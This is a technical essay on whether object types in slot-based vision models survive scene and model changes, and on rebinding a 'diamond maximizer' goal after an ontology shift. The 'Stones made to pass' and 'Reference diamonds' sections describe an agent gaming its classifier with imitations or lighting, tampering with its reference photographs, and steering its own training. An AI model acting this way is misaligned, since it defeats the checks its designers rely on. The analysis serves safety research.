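Three things can then go wrong. The model may divide the scene badly, such as by putting the diamond and the mug in one slot. It may give the diamond its own slot, but that slot may now lie nearer to the code for glass than to the code for diamond. Or the scene may contain a kind of object missing from the training pictures, such as moissanite, which gets the code for diamond because no other code is nearer.

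These errors can partly cancel out in the total count. Suppose a new room contains 100 diamonds and 20 moissanites. The model segments 90 of the diamonds correctly, but 15 of those get the code for glass, while all the moissanites get the code for diamond. If the ten badly segmented diamonds add nothing to the count, it includes 75 diamonds and 20 moissanites. The total of 95 is close to the correct 100, and a segmentation score would suggest that the model had handled 90% of the diamonds correctly.

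### Dividing unfamiliar scenes

Slot models trained on varied photographs divide unfamiliar scenes fairly well. Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* on eight datasets totalling 25,323 pictures, from rendered solids to photographs. Their own model starts from DINOSAUR but also trains the image encoder, which DINOSAUR leaves unchanged. The table gives this model's foreground ARI after training on the same dataset as the test pictures and after training only on COCO.

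| Test pictures | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C | 71.9 | 76.4 |
| YCB | 71.1 | 69.9 |
| MOVi-E | 82.0 | 75.1 |
| ClevrTex | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| ScanNet | 63.8 | 55.4 |

On unfamiliar scenes, scores drop by seven or eight points on three of these datasets, very little on YCB and not at all on MOVi-C. When Didolkar and colleagues varied the training data for the original DINOSAUR, it transferred well from photographs to rendered scenes but poorly in the other direction. Its results on new datasets stopped improving after about 16,000 training pictures, so adding more pictures of the same kind would probably not remove the remaining errors.

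Someone also has to choose how many slots the model uses. Didolkar and colleagues set this number separately for each test dataset, based on how many objects they expected. A diamond maximizer changes the number of objects by making diamonds. With too few slots, the model tends to merge related objects, and with too many it tends to split them. Even with the right number, it may use two slots for the parts of a motorbike and put both riders in a third. Most diamonds are small, and the model can lose very small objects in the background, as it did with some cars on a bridge.

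A designer who counts diamonds needs to know whether the model is merging objects or splitting them. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) proposes separate scores for the two errors, modelled on precision and recall, whereas a single ARI figure doesn't distinguish them.

Objects in unusual places seem to cause less trouble than expected. The model in *Spotlight Attention* (2023) learns from its training pictures where objects are likely to be. Its segmentation and reconstruction both improved on altered versions of ClevrTex, even though what it had learned about location could have been a handicap in new scenes.

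Another approach is to train on more kinds of scene. Liao, Jogan and colleagues (2025), in *FORLA*, trained one slot model on seven datasets, three of surgery and four of everyday scenes. Each dataset stays on its own computer with its own copy of the model, and a server regularly averages the slot attention weights across the copies, along with the weights of a small network that prepares the image features. On average, the shared model correctly located an object in 63.0% of pictures, compared with 56.8% for separate models for each dataset and 58.8% for the best model trained on all the pictures pooled together. Using one shared model for surgery and another for everyday scenes raised the average to 67.4%.

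All the test pictures came from the seven datasets used in training, so these results don't show how the model would do on a new dataset. They also cover only where objects are. A goal about scissors would need kitchen scissors and surgical scissors to have similar slots, and Liao and colleagues did not test whether they do.

### Correct masks with altered contents

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) ran the first large study to separate masks from slot contents in changed scenes, *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*. They trained 250 models on five sets of artificial scenes, using four object-centric designs, including slot attention, and two ordinary autoencoders for comparison. They then froze each model, used 10,000 pictures to teach a small network to predict an object's properties from its slot, and changed the test scenes.

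In some scenes they gave a single object a new colour or a texture from Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, and in others they added a triangle, a shape the scenes had never contained. A new colour or shape usually did not worsen segmentation, although slot attention on Tetrominoes was an exception. The new texture moderately worsened segmentation in some cases. Predictions of the altered or added object's remaining properties often became much worse, while those for the other objects hardly changed.

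If a yellow lamp moves every diamond's slot by the same amount, a classifier trained on a few pictures taken under the lamp could still tell diamond from glass. If the slots lose the difference between diamond and glass, no classifier can recover it, so labelling more examples won't repair a diamond goal. To check which had happened, Dittadi and colleagues trained new predictors on slots from altered scenes. These did little better than the old predictors, which suggests that the slots had lost information.

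CLEVR objects come in two materials, but Dittadi and colleagues did not test predictions of material for an object with a new colour or texture. Such a test would provide the evidence most needed for a diamond goal.

They also changed whole scenes. Covering part of the picture with a grey square, or adding more objects, usually did little harm to segmentation. Cropping the picture and enlarging the centre often did a lot of harm, and a robot produces a similar change whenever it moves its camera closer to a table. Property predictions also got worse in many of these scenes, and retraining the predictors recovered only a little of the loss. Locatello and colleagues had found a gentler decline when they trained slot attention on labelled properties in scenes of up to six objects and tested it on scenes with more.

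Newer models use pretrained image features, which might make slots more robust. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested such models on new combinations of familiar properties. Their version of CLEVRTex has 192 objects, each a different combination of shape, size and material. They reserved a fifth of these for testing and trained on progressively smaller subsets of the rest. A second network then used the slots to answer questions about the pictures.

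A question-answering network using a DINOSAUR model's slots answered 82.5% of questions about the reserved objects correctly when trained on the most varied set. Accuracy fell to 73.3% with about half as many combinations in training and to 55.5% with about a quarter, where the unmodified image features scored about the same (55.4%). Slots had a clear advantage when the question-answering network was smaller. With the middle training set, for example, they scored 71.1% and the image features 58.8%. This is mildly encouraging for a type classifier, which is likely to be small.

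Some of the decline came from the question-answering network rather than the slots. When Kapl and colleagues gave that network the true properties of every object, it still did notably worse on new combinations if it had trained on fewer combinations. A classifier trained only on round diamonds and square glass might therefore reject a square diamond even if the slot recorded its material perfectly. A designer can reduce this risk by photographing diamonds and glass in as many shapes and sizes as possible.

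### Planning in changed scenes

A robot that still reaches its goal in a changed scene may have kept its slot types intact. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compared how well three world models support planning in two simulated tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into position and moving a cube with a robot arm. SlotContrast-WM predicts slots, DINO-WM predicts the features of image patches, and LeWM compresses the whole picture into one vector. The first two use pretrained image features, but LeWM learns its own.

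The first experiment varied the quality of the slots. On the block task, success was closely correlated with foreground ARI (0.96) until the slots were good, and further improvement then made little difference. The best slots in this comparison gave a success rate of 84.7%, compared with 74.7% for an encoder that mixed objects with the background.

The next tests changed one feature of the scene at a time. In the block task, this was the colour, size or shape of the objects, the background colour, or an added distracting object. In the cube task, it was the colour of the cube, robot or floor, the size of the cube, the lighting, or a five-degree change in camera angle. When the appearance of objects changed in the block task, SlotContrast-WM did best, DINO-WM got moderately worse, and LeWM failed almost completely. A new background colour was hard for all three. In the cube task, both models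 with pretrained features stayed close to their normal success rates, so much of the robustness seems to come from the features rather than the slots. All three models failed with new shapes, which also change how objects push against each other.

This success doesn't require stable types. As in *Slot-MPC*, the planner reduces the distance between the predicted slots and the slots of a goal picture. If both pictures have the same new lighting, and it moves every slot by the same vector $\Delta$, the distance stays the same:

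$$\lVert(\hat s+\Delta)-(s^G+\Delta)\rVert=\lVert\hat s-s^G\rVert$$

A stored code stays fixed when the lighting changes, but an object's slot can move. Suppose the codes for diamond and glass are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a diamond's slot is at (0.8, 0.3). If the lamp adds (−0.2, 0.4), the slot moves to (0.6, 0.7) and the diamond counts as glass, though the robot could still carry it to the right place.

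### Measuring whether a type survives

Segmentation scores don't measure this either, because a model can outline a stone perfectly and still give it the wrong code. Didolkar and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not fully evaluate what slots contain, and suggest adding category prediction.

Segmentation quality can still help in choosing between models. Dittadi and colleagues found that, in familiar scenes, models with a higher ARI also allowed better predictions of object properties. But when the researchers changed one object, its mask usually stayed good while the property predictions got worse, so a high ARI in a new scene is poor evidence that the slot types still hold there.

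Improving segmentation might even make types harder to find. In the pretrained features that DINOSAUR uses, the strongest patterns often group objects or parts of the same kind, such as human heads. After Didolkar and colleagues trained the encoder to find objects, the strongest patterns separated one person from another. This helps with counting, but a codebook depends on what two people, or two diamonds, have in common. The slots must still reconstruct the original features, so they presumably keep much of this shared information, though perhaps in a form that is harder for a codebook or clustering algorithm to use.

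No published study seems to measure how often slots keep their codes or clusters when the scene changes and the weights stay fixed. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) come closest in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*. They trained a classifier to assign an ImageNet category to each of six slots, then checked whether any slot had the picture's correct label. At least one slot did for 96.5% of ordinary pictures from 200 categories, 91.3% of newly collected photographs, and 82.3% of pictures with noise, blur or simulated weather, but only 52.7% of drawings, paintings and other artistic versions.

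This is a lenient test, because the correct label may belong to a slot that covers the wrong part of the picture. It also compares different pictures, so it can't show whether one particular object changed type. A direct test would be fairly cheap. A designer could photograph the same hundred diamonds in ordinary scenes and again in changed ones, keep those that the model segmented well both times, and calculate

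$$\text{stability}=\Pr\big[k(s')=17\ \big|\ k(s)=17\big]$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are a diamond's slots before and after the change, and 17 is the code for diamond. The same test on glass would show how many pieces had moved into the diamond cell.

### Declining to name a type

An object of a new kind needs different treatment because its type is not on the list. Nearest-code lookup still assigns it one of the existing types, as does the classifier that Dai and colleagues trained. In one picture of a person holding a stingray, the classifier initially labelled the slots covering the person's arms as a basset hound.

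The simplest way to decline to assign a type is to require a minimum probability. *Multi-Attribute Open Set Recognition* (2022) cites earlier work that found this approach inadequate. Like CTRL-O's contrastive score, the usual probabilities only compare the listed types with each other, so an object far from all of them can still get a high probability. Suppose a classifier scores diamond by a slot's first component and glass by its second. A typical diamond at (1, 0) gets a diamond probability of 73%, while an unfamiliar object at (20, 10) gets over 99.99%.

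A distance cut-off avoids this by accepting a slot only if it lies close enough to known diamonds. Ordinary distance treats every direction in slot space alike, which is a poor fit if position varies a lot and material hardly at all. *Open World Object Detection* (2024), a survey, lists the Mahalanobis distance as one alternative:

$$D(s)^2=(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average slot for known diamonds, and $\Sigma$ describes how much their slots vary in each direction. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for position and 0.1 for the material component. A difference of 2 in position is then 2 standard deviations, while a difference of 0.5 in material is 5, so the second stone is more unusual even though it is closer by ordinary distance.

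This works well when the diamonds form one compact group, but a density rule may do better when they form a long curved band. HDBSCAN leaves isolated points outside its clusters, and a designer could treat new slots similarly, accepting one as a diamond only if, say, its fifth-nearest known diamond is within a certain distance. The known diamonds should come from a fixed, checked collection, so that the agent's imitations can't widen the type as they could with MetaSlot's moving codes.

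The combination of objects in a picture can also help show whether the picture is unlike the training data. Dai and colleagues record which categories appeared together in training. Among pictures of plants and animals very unlike ImageNet's categories, 67.9% produced a combination that the training pictures had never produced, such as a penguin with a camel. Their method uses whether a combination is new to decide how to score the picture, but does not reject new combinations outright. Outright rejection would work badly for a diamond maximizer, because a kitchen with forty diamonds is also a combination that no training picture contained.

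### Missed diamonds and false ones

A stricter cut-off excludes more of the other stones but also rejects more real diamonds. Dai and colleagues set theirs to accept 95% of pictures from known categories. With their better image features, it also accepted 10% of the unfamiliar plants and animals. It accepted 78% of pictures from a dataset of categories closely related to the known ones, which was still the lowest figure among the ten methods they compared using those features.

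Suppose such rates applied to stones, and a room contained 100 diamonds and 1,000 stones of unfamiliar kinds. If the unfamiliar stones looked very different from diamonds, the classifier would accept 95 diamonds and about 100 other stones. If they were close imitations, it would accept 95 diamonds and about 780 other stones, so only 11% of the stones it accepted would be diamonds.

For an agent that maximises the count, accepting false diamonds does far more damage than missing real ones. If the cut-off rejects every yellow diamond, the agent will make clear ones, which are still diamonds. But if it accepts even one imitation that is easy to make, the agent may make nothing else. A designer should therefore tolerate quite a high rate of missed diamonds.

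A strict cut-off has side effects. The agent might burn yellow diamonds as fuel, since they add nothing to $U$. It would also have a reason to keep every room lit like the training pictures. In a place where the cut-off rejected everything, it would have no reason to make diamonds at all. Sending rejected stones for a scratch test or a laboratory check would reduce these problems, and only the doubtful stones would need the extra work.

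### Stones made to pass

These error rates don't apply to objects that an agent chooses because they raise $U$. Suppose only one glass design in 10,000 passes as diamond. The classifier is almost never wrong on a random piece of glass, but an agent that tries 50,000 random designs in its world model has a 99.3% chance ($1-0.9999^{50000}$) of finding at least one that passes. It could also leave the glass alone and look for a lamp or camera angle that moves the slot into the diamond cell.

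No published experiment seems to have optimised objects or images against a slot type, so it isn't known how hard it is to find ones that fool it. The clearest warning from an object-based agent is still the case where a puck's identity number ended up on the robot's arm. That number labelled one individual object, but a type label could be exploited in a similar way.

The planner in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* provides some evidence that a fairly intense search over slots doesn't automatically end in cheating. For each plan, it samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that bring the predicted slots closest to the goal slots, and samples again around those. It does this for 30 rounds, which makes 9,000 candidates selected purely by distance in slot space. Nazirjonov and colleagues judged success by the true positions of the objects, and the planner still succeeded in 84.7% of trials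 on the block task. But this agent could only push a block. It couldn't make a new object or change the lighting, and fewer imitations would match a goal picture than would match a type.

Attacks on other world models suggest that very small changes to an image can be enough. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests agents in simulated control tasks by altering the pixels they see within a narrow limit. The altered images look almost the same to a person, but the attacks can change which parts of the image affect the agent's actions. These agents don't use slots, and an attacker who edits pixels has finer control than a robot with a lamp. Being able to paint or engrave its glass would give a robot more control.

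A distance cut-off gives partial protection. It removes the reward for bizarre objects with extreme scores, like the one at (20, 10), which an optimiser would otherwise find quickly. But it can't reject a piece of glass whose slot lies right beside the diamond code, because it checks only the slot's position, not what produced it.

A designer can at least measure the error rate on the stones the agent actually makes. If 6% of them were imitations, there would be only about a 5% chance that a random sample of 50 contained no imitations, so 50 clean laboratory results would be reasonable evidence that the rate was lower. Those results would not be evidence about stones the agent makes after it finds a new method, so the designer would have to keep checking for as long as the agent keeps searching.

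## Finding the same type again in a changed model

Further training can change code 17 from representing diamonds to representing fish kettles, so a goal might be safer if it contained a procedure for finding diamonds in whatever model the agent currently has, instead of mentioning code 17. The procedure would run again after every change to the model.

Arbital illustrates the need for such utility rebinding with an agent that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, and whose goal counts carbon atoms of that kind. Experiments then reveal nuclear physics. The simplest explanation the agent can consider is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent therefore tries to make diamond in the universe outside the computer and ignores the diamonds around it. The commonsense conclusion is instead that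 a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital describes finding a formula for this as an open problem and offers no candidates.

### Rerunning an identification program

Arbital suggests a possible solution, in which the designer writes a program that searches the agent's model for diamonds and reruns it whenever the representation changes. The program could recognise diamonds by a structural description, by tracing the causes of diamond pictures, or by asking the programmers.

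The programmers could describe carbon by its structure, as a thing made of six X's near six Y's and six Z's that shares X's with four similar things in a tetrahedron. This description works whatever number the model gives to carbon, but the programmers have to understand the representation well enough to guess how carbon would appear in it. A model whose slots represent only gems contains no such pattern. A description of behaviour, such as "steel doesn't scratch it", would suit slots better, but the program would then also have to find scratches in the new model.

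Tracing causes requires a model that represents causes explicitly. The program takes labelled pictures of diamonds and looks for whatever produced them. But the lamp and the camera also helped produce them, so the program needs a way to choose among the causes. Even a model written in causal terms might represent the world only by simulating some other program, which would hide the diamonds again. Arbital also mentions that a distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of the agent, so that the superintelligence's computer became the most probable cause of everything the agent saw.

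When several things in the model match, it would help to ask the programmers. Arbital prefers this to letting the agent optimise for a mixture of the matches. However, the goal then has to specify who the programmers are, and that definition can break in the same way. For example, an agent that thinks of programmers as made of carbon atoms might find only quantum fields after a change to its model. The programmers could instead inspect the model themselves, but they would have to do so again after each change. Arbital says this might work in practice if the updates came slowly enough or left some levels of the model intact.

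### Reference diamonds

For slots, the simplest identification program uses examples. The designer keeps photographs of 100 diamonds and 100 pieces of glass, with each stone outlined and labelled. After every change to the model, the designer encodes the photographs again, finds the slot for each stone and adopts the code that most of the diamonds share:

$$k^*=\arg\max_k\ \sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathbf{1}\big[k(s_i)=k\big]$$

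where $s_i$ is the new slot for reference diamond $i$. If 97 of the diamonds now have code 88, the goal switches from code 17 to code 88. This handles renumbered clusters and reset codes, and slots that have all drifted together.

It works less well when the diamonds scatter:

| New code | Reference diamonds | Reference glass |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 60 | 2 |
| 140 | 40 | 20 |
| All others | 0 | 78 |

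The rule adopts code 88, so the agent stops valuing two diamonds in five. Adding code 140 recovers them but also makes the agent value a fifth of the glass. Two-thirds of the reference stones under code 140 are diamonds, but only because the designer photographed equal numbers of each. In a world with ten pieces of glass for every diamond, code 140 would cover 200 pieces of glass for every 40 diamonds, so only one in six of the stones under that code would be a diamond.

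A close split also makes the goal unstable. If 20 reference diamonds are divided 11 to 9, two slots crossing a boundary can reverse the majority. The goal would then switch from one group of diamonds to the other, even though the model had hardly changed.

The designer could use the references to train a new classifier each time instead of adopting a code. Dedhia and Jha report that their slots generalise better from a fixed amount of annotation than the traditional approach, so a modest set of photographs might be enough. The classifier would handle scatter better, but neither method can correct for an irrelevant feature that the reference diamonds share.

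Suppose every reference diamond lies on black velvet and every piece of glass on a wooden table. If the old model sorted stones by material, code 17 may have stood for diamond. If the new model sorts them by background, 97 of the diamonds might share the code for things on velvet, and the rule would adopt that code. The high agreement would look reassuring, but the agent would start buying things on velvet. This can happen because only the photographs carry over to the new model, and they don't separate diamond from velvet as the old code did. Photographing both materials on both backgrounds would fix this confound, but the designer has to think of each confound, and any that remain will affect every later search.

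However the stones are arranged, the labels remain a confound because a person made them. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the alignment organisation ARC, illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A second network, the reporter, is trained on human labels to report whether the diamond is still there. It could learn to read the answer from the AI's model of the vault, or to predict what a person would say after watching the video. Both methods fit the training labels perfectly if the labels contain no errors, but they give different answers when a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

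ARC considers penalising the reporter for complexity, hoping that reading the answer from the AI's model is simpler than simulating a person. But the translation from the AI's model into human terms may grow as the model moves from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields, while the simulated person stays the same size. ARC is more hopeful about a penalty on computing time, because a reporter that reads the answer can reuse work the AI has already done.

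Laboratory labels would make the reference diamonds more reliable, but a new classifier could still learn "what the laboratory would certify" instead of "diamond". The two concepts pick out the same stones until the agent makes a fake that the laboratory would certify.

Rerunning the search also gives the agent something new to manipulate. It could replace the photographs, or steer its own training so that glass ends up with the same code as the reference diamonds. Arbital's research agenda therefore includes designing an agent that treats the boundaries of its goal as a historical fact that its future actions can't change. Keeping the photographs out of the agent's reach would help prevent it from replacing them, but wouldn't help prevent it from steering its training.

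### Mapping new states onto old ones

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, translates the whole goal at once instead of searching for diamonds. His old and new models each have a finite number of hidden states. For every action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both models have the same actions and sensors.

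A map $\phi$ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If $U$ is the old goal, the value of a new state $s'$ is

$$U'(s')=\sum_s \phi(s\mid s')\,U(s)$$

A second map, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc chooses the maps so that each model can simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as taking the action in the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. The maps therefore minimise

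$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\Vert\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\Vert\,A_0\phi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\Vert\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)+D\big(A_0\,\Vert\,A_1\phi^{-1}\big)$$

where 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over columns) measures how far an approximation is from the true probabilities. (The printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows de Blanc's description.)

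In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four cells, can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five cells. The best map from ten runs of a simple search was:

| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
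| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect. The middle of the corridor is less clear. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 2, new cell 2 would have a value of 1 and new cell 3 about 0.5. Translating new cell 3 into the old model and back returns the same cell only 28% of the time.

This method needs no labels for diamonds in the new model, because it relies on how states respond to actions. It can therefore fail where types based on behaviour fail. If diamond and glass respond identically to every available action and produce the same sensor readings, a map that swaps them scores as well as the correct one. The search can also get stuck in local optima, and de Blanc's runs ended in several different ones.

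Size is a more immediate obstacle. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. Seven slots with 512 possible codes each have about $2\times10^{15}$ combinations, even ignoring order, and $\phi$ would need a column for each. A designer could try mapping individual codes instead of whole scenes. This would need only 512 columns but would leave out interactions between objects.

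*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a simpler kind of translation. If $\hat\lambda$ gives the new features of a situation and $\lambda$ its old features, a linear ontology translation is a linear map $\Psi$ with

$$\Psi\big(\hat\lambda(\xi)\big)=\lambda(\xi)\quad\text{for every situation } \xi$$

A designer who kept a copy of the old encoder could run both encoders on thousands of unlabelled pictures and fit the map $\Psi$ to the results. But no such map exists if the new encoder gives the same features to two situations that the old one distinguished, such as one with a diamond and one with a piece of glass.

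### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is certain to exist. They study latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain its observations, such as the temperature of a gas. Suppose the old and new models both predict two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The models must give the same probabilities for these observations, and each model's latent variables must explain everything the two have in common:

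$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call this second condition mediation. The old variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone determines it. Temperature is approximately a natural latent. Measuring either of two distant parts of a gas reveals the temperature of both, and once that temperature is known, the details of one part give no further information about the other.

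The theorem applies when the models agree on the observations and mediation holds in both. The old variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the new ones if and only if it is a natural latent. If it is a natural latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it, so it is part of what they share, and the new variables explain everything they share. Conversely, a new model could use $X_1$ itself as its latent variable, and the old variable could then be recovered only if $X_1$ determined it. The same holds for $X_2$.

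If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{med}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{red}$ bits, the new variables leave at most $\epsilon_{med}+2\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about the old one.

Suppose the old variable is whether a stone is diamond or glass, with both equally common (1 bit to recover), and the observations are two photographs of it. If each photograph leaves a 10% chance of error, $\epsilon_{red}$ is about 0.47 bits. Even with perfect mediation, the bound is then 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing. With a 1% chance of error, the bound falls to 0.16 bits. The guarantee is therefore useful only if each observation nearly determines the answer by itself. A photograph of a good imitation won't do that, but each of two independent sets of laboratory tests might.

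A slot type also fails mediation, because two photographs of a diamond share its colour and cut as well as its material. This need not prevent us from recovering the type, because only the new model's variables have to satisfy mediation, and they can include colour and cut. The type would then be some function of the whole new slot, not necessarily a single code, and the theorem doesn't give a method for finding that function.

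An earlier essay by Wentworth and Lorell, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, comes closest to testing this on something like a slot type. They clustered about 150 iris flowers by four measurements, in two training runs with different starting points. Each run's cluster labels contained 1.57 bits of information, and knowing a flower's label in one run left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. So the types mostly survived retraining, at least on a small dataset with the same four measurements each time.

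The essay's version of redundancy requires that a flower's cluster can still be identified when any one measurement is missing. Slots divided into blocks would tend to fail this test because they separate properties, which is also what makes them attractive. If only one block records material, removing it removes the diamond type. Observations of the same stone at widely separated times would be better measurements, since its material should be detectable both times. The essay makes a similar argument about the shape of a teacup. Its method combines the shapes of all the objects in a scene, and slots might fix this by keeping each object separate. But the essay treats nouns as clusters of shapes, and a diamond and a piece of glass can have the same shape.

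The requirement that the models make the same predictions is harder to meet, because further training is meant to change those predictions. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one commenter concedes that the theorem isn't always robust when the predictions agree only approximately, and expects updates on new information to run into this problem. A version of the theorem based on a different mathematical framework partly avoids this problem.

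A translation would also have to be connected to what the agent wants. As *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues, a system that pursues human goals needs to build its own goals on human concepts, not just keep track of them.

### Diamonds without a slot of their own

So far, each diamond has kept a slot in the new model. ARC warns that the best new model may discard familiar variables such as "diamond". Arbital predicts that a more efficient way of representing diamonds will appear long before any new physics does, so a slot model might well face this problem before it has to deal with new physics.

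Suppose the new model gives every facet of a gem its own slot. The designer re-encodes the reference photographs, takes the slot that best fits each diamond and finds that 97 of these slots share a code. That code now stands for facets. An agent that counted such slots would value a stone with 57 facets more than three times as highly as one with 17, so it would recut its diamonds instead of making more, and it might also cut facets in glass.

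Labels for whole scenes would remain more useful after this change than labels for slots. A reference photograph could be labelled "four grams of diamond", and the designer could train a new function of all the slots to predict that total, as Zaheer and colleagues trained a network on sums of digits. The function could combine any number of facet slots into one diamond. It would probably need more photographs, though, because a total gives less information than a label on every stone.

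A model might also describe the same diamond at several levels. In Arbital's example, an agent represents an airplane by its wings when it does aerodynamics and by its atoms when it does chemistry. Arbital says nobody has yet proposed a theory of probability for multi-level models. A goal that added up everything labelled as diamond could count a stone once as a gem and again as a collection of atoms.

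### Whether carbon-14 counts

All these methods are meant to find a boundary that the old model already had. Sometimes the new model includes a distinction that the old goal didn't cover, and then somebody has to decide where the boundary goes. In Arbital's example, a diamond maximizer discovers neutrons and has to decide whether carbon-14 is carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but each nucleus has two extra neutrons.

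The reference diamonds can't settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as a diamond, because none of them is made of carbon-14. "Six protons" and "six protons with six or seven neutrons" fit them equally well. The old model doesn't help much either. It would classify a carbon-14 diamond as a diamond, but only because it can't detect neutrons, and it would classify an undetectable imitation as a diamond for the same reason. Yudkowsky's definition settles the question by allowing any number of neutrons, but he knew about neutrons when he wrote it.

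The decision can affect parts of the goal that seemed unimportant before. Counting atoms and summing mass give the same ranking if all carbon atoms weigh the same. But a carbon-14 atom weighs about 17% more than a carbon-12 atom, so an agent that sums mass would prefer carbon-14. Carbon-14 is also radioactive, and half of it decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Whether this decay matters depends on why someone wanted the diamonds.

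Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. We may know exactly how their brains differ from ours and still have to decide which differences matter. *Implications of automated ontology identification* gives a similar example of a surgical plan that would turn a dog into its mirror image. The dog would look healthy but starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-imaged diamond would be fine. The geometrical change is the same in both cases, so a system can't identify the harmful one without information about what people value in dogs and diamonds.

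A commenter in the discussion there replies that the boundary doesn't have to cover every case. The identification program can return "ambiguous", and the agent can keep to plans that produce unambiguous diamonds. This seems to work for carbon-14, since the agent can make plenty of diamond without it. Arbital likewise suggests first rebinding the goal to carbon-12 and then asking about the edge cases. However, about 1% of the carbon in ordinary diamonds is carbon-13. If the program labeled every stone containing any carbon-13 ambiguous, none of the reference diamonds would count.
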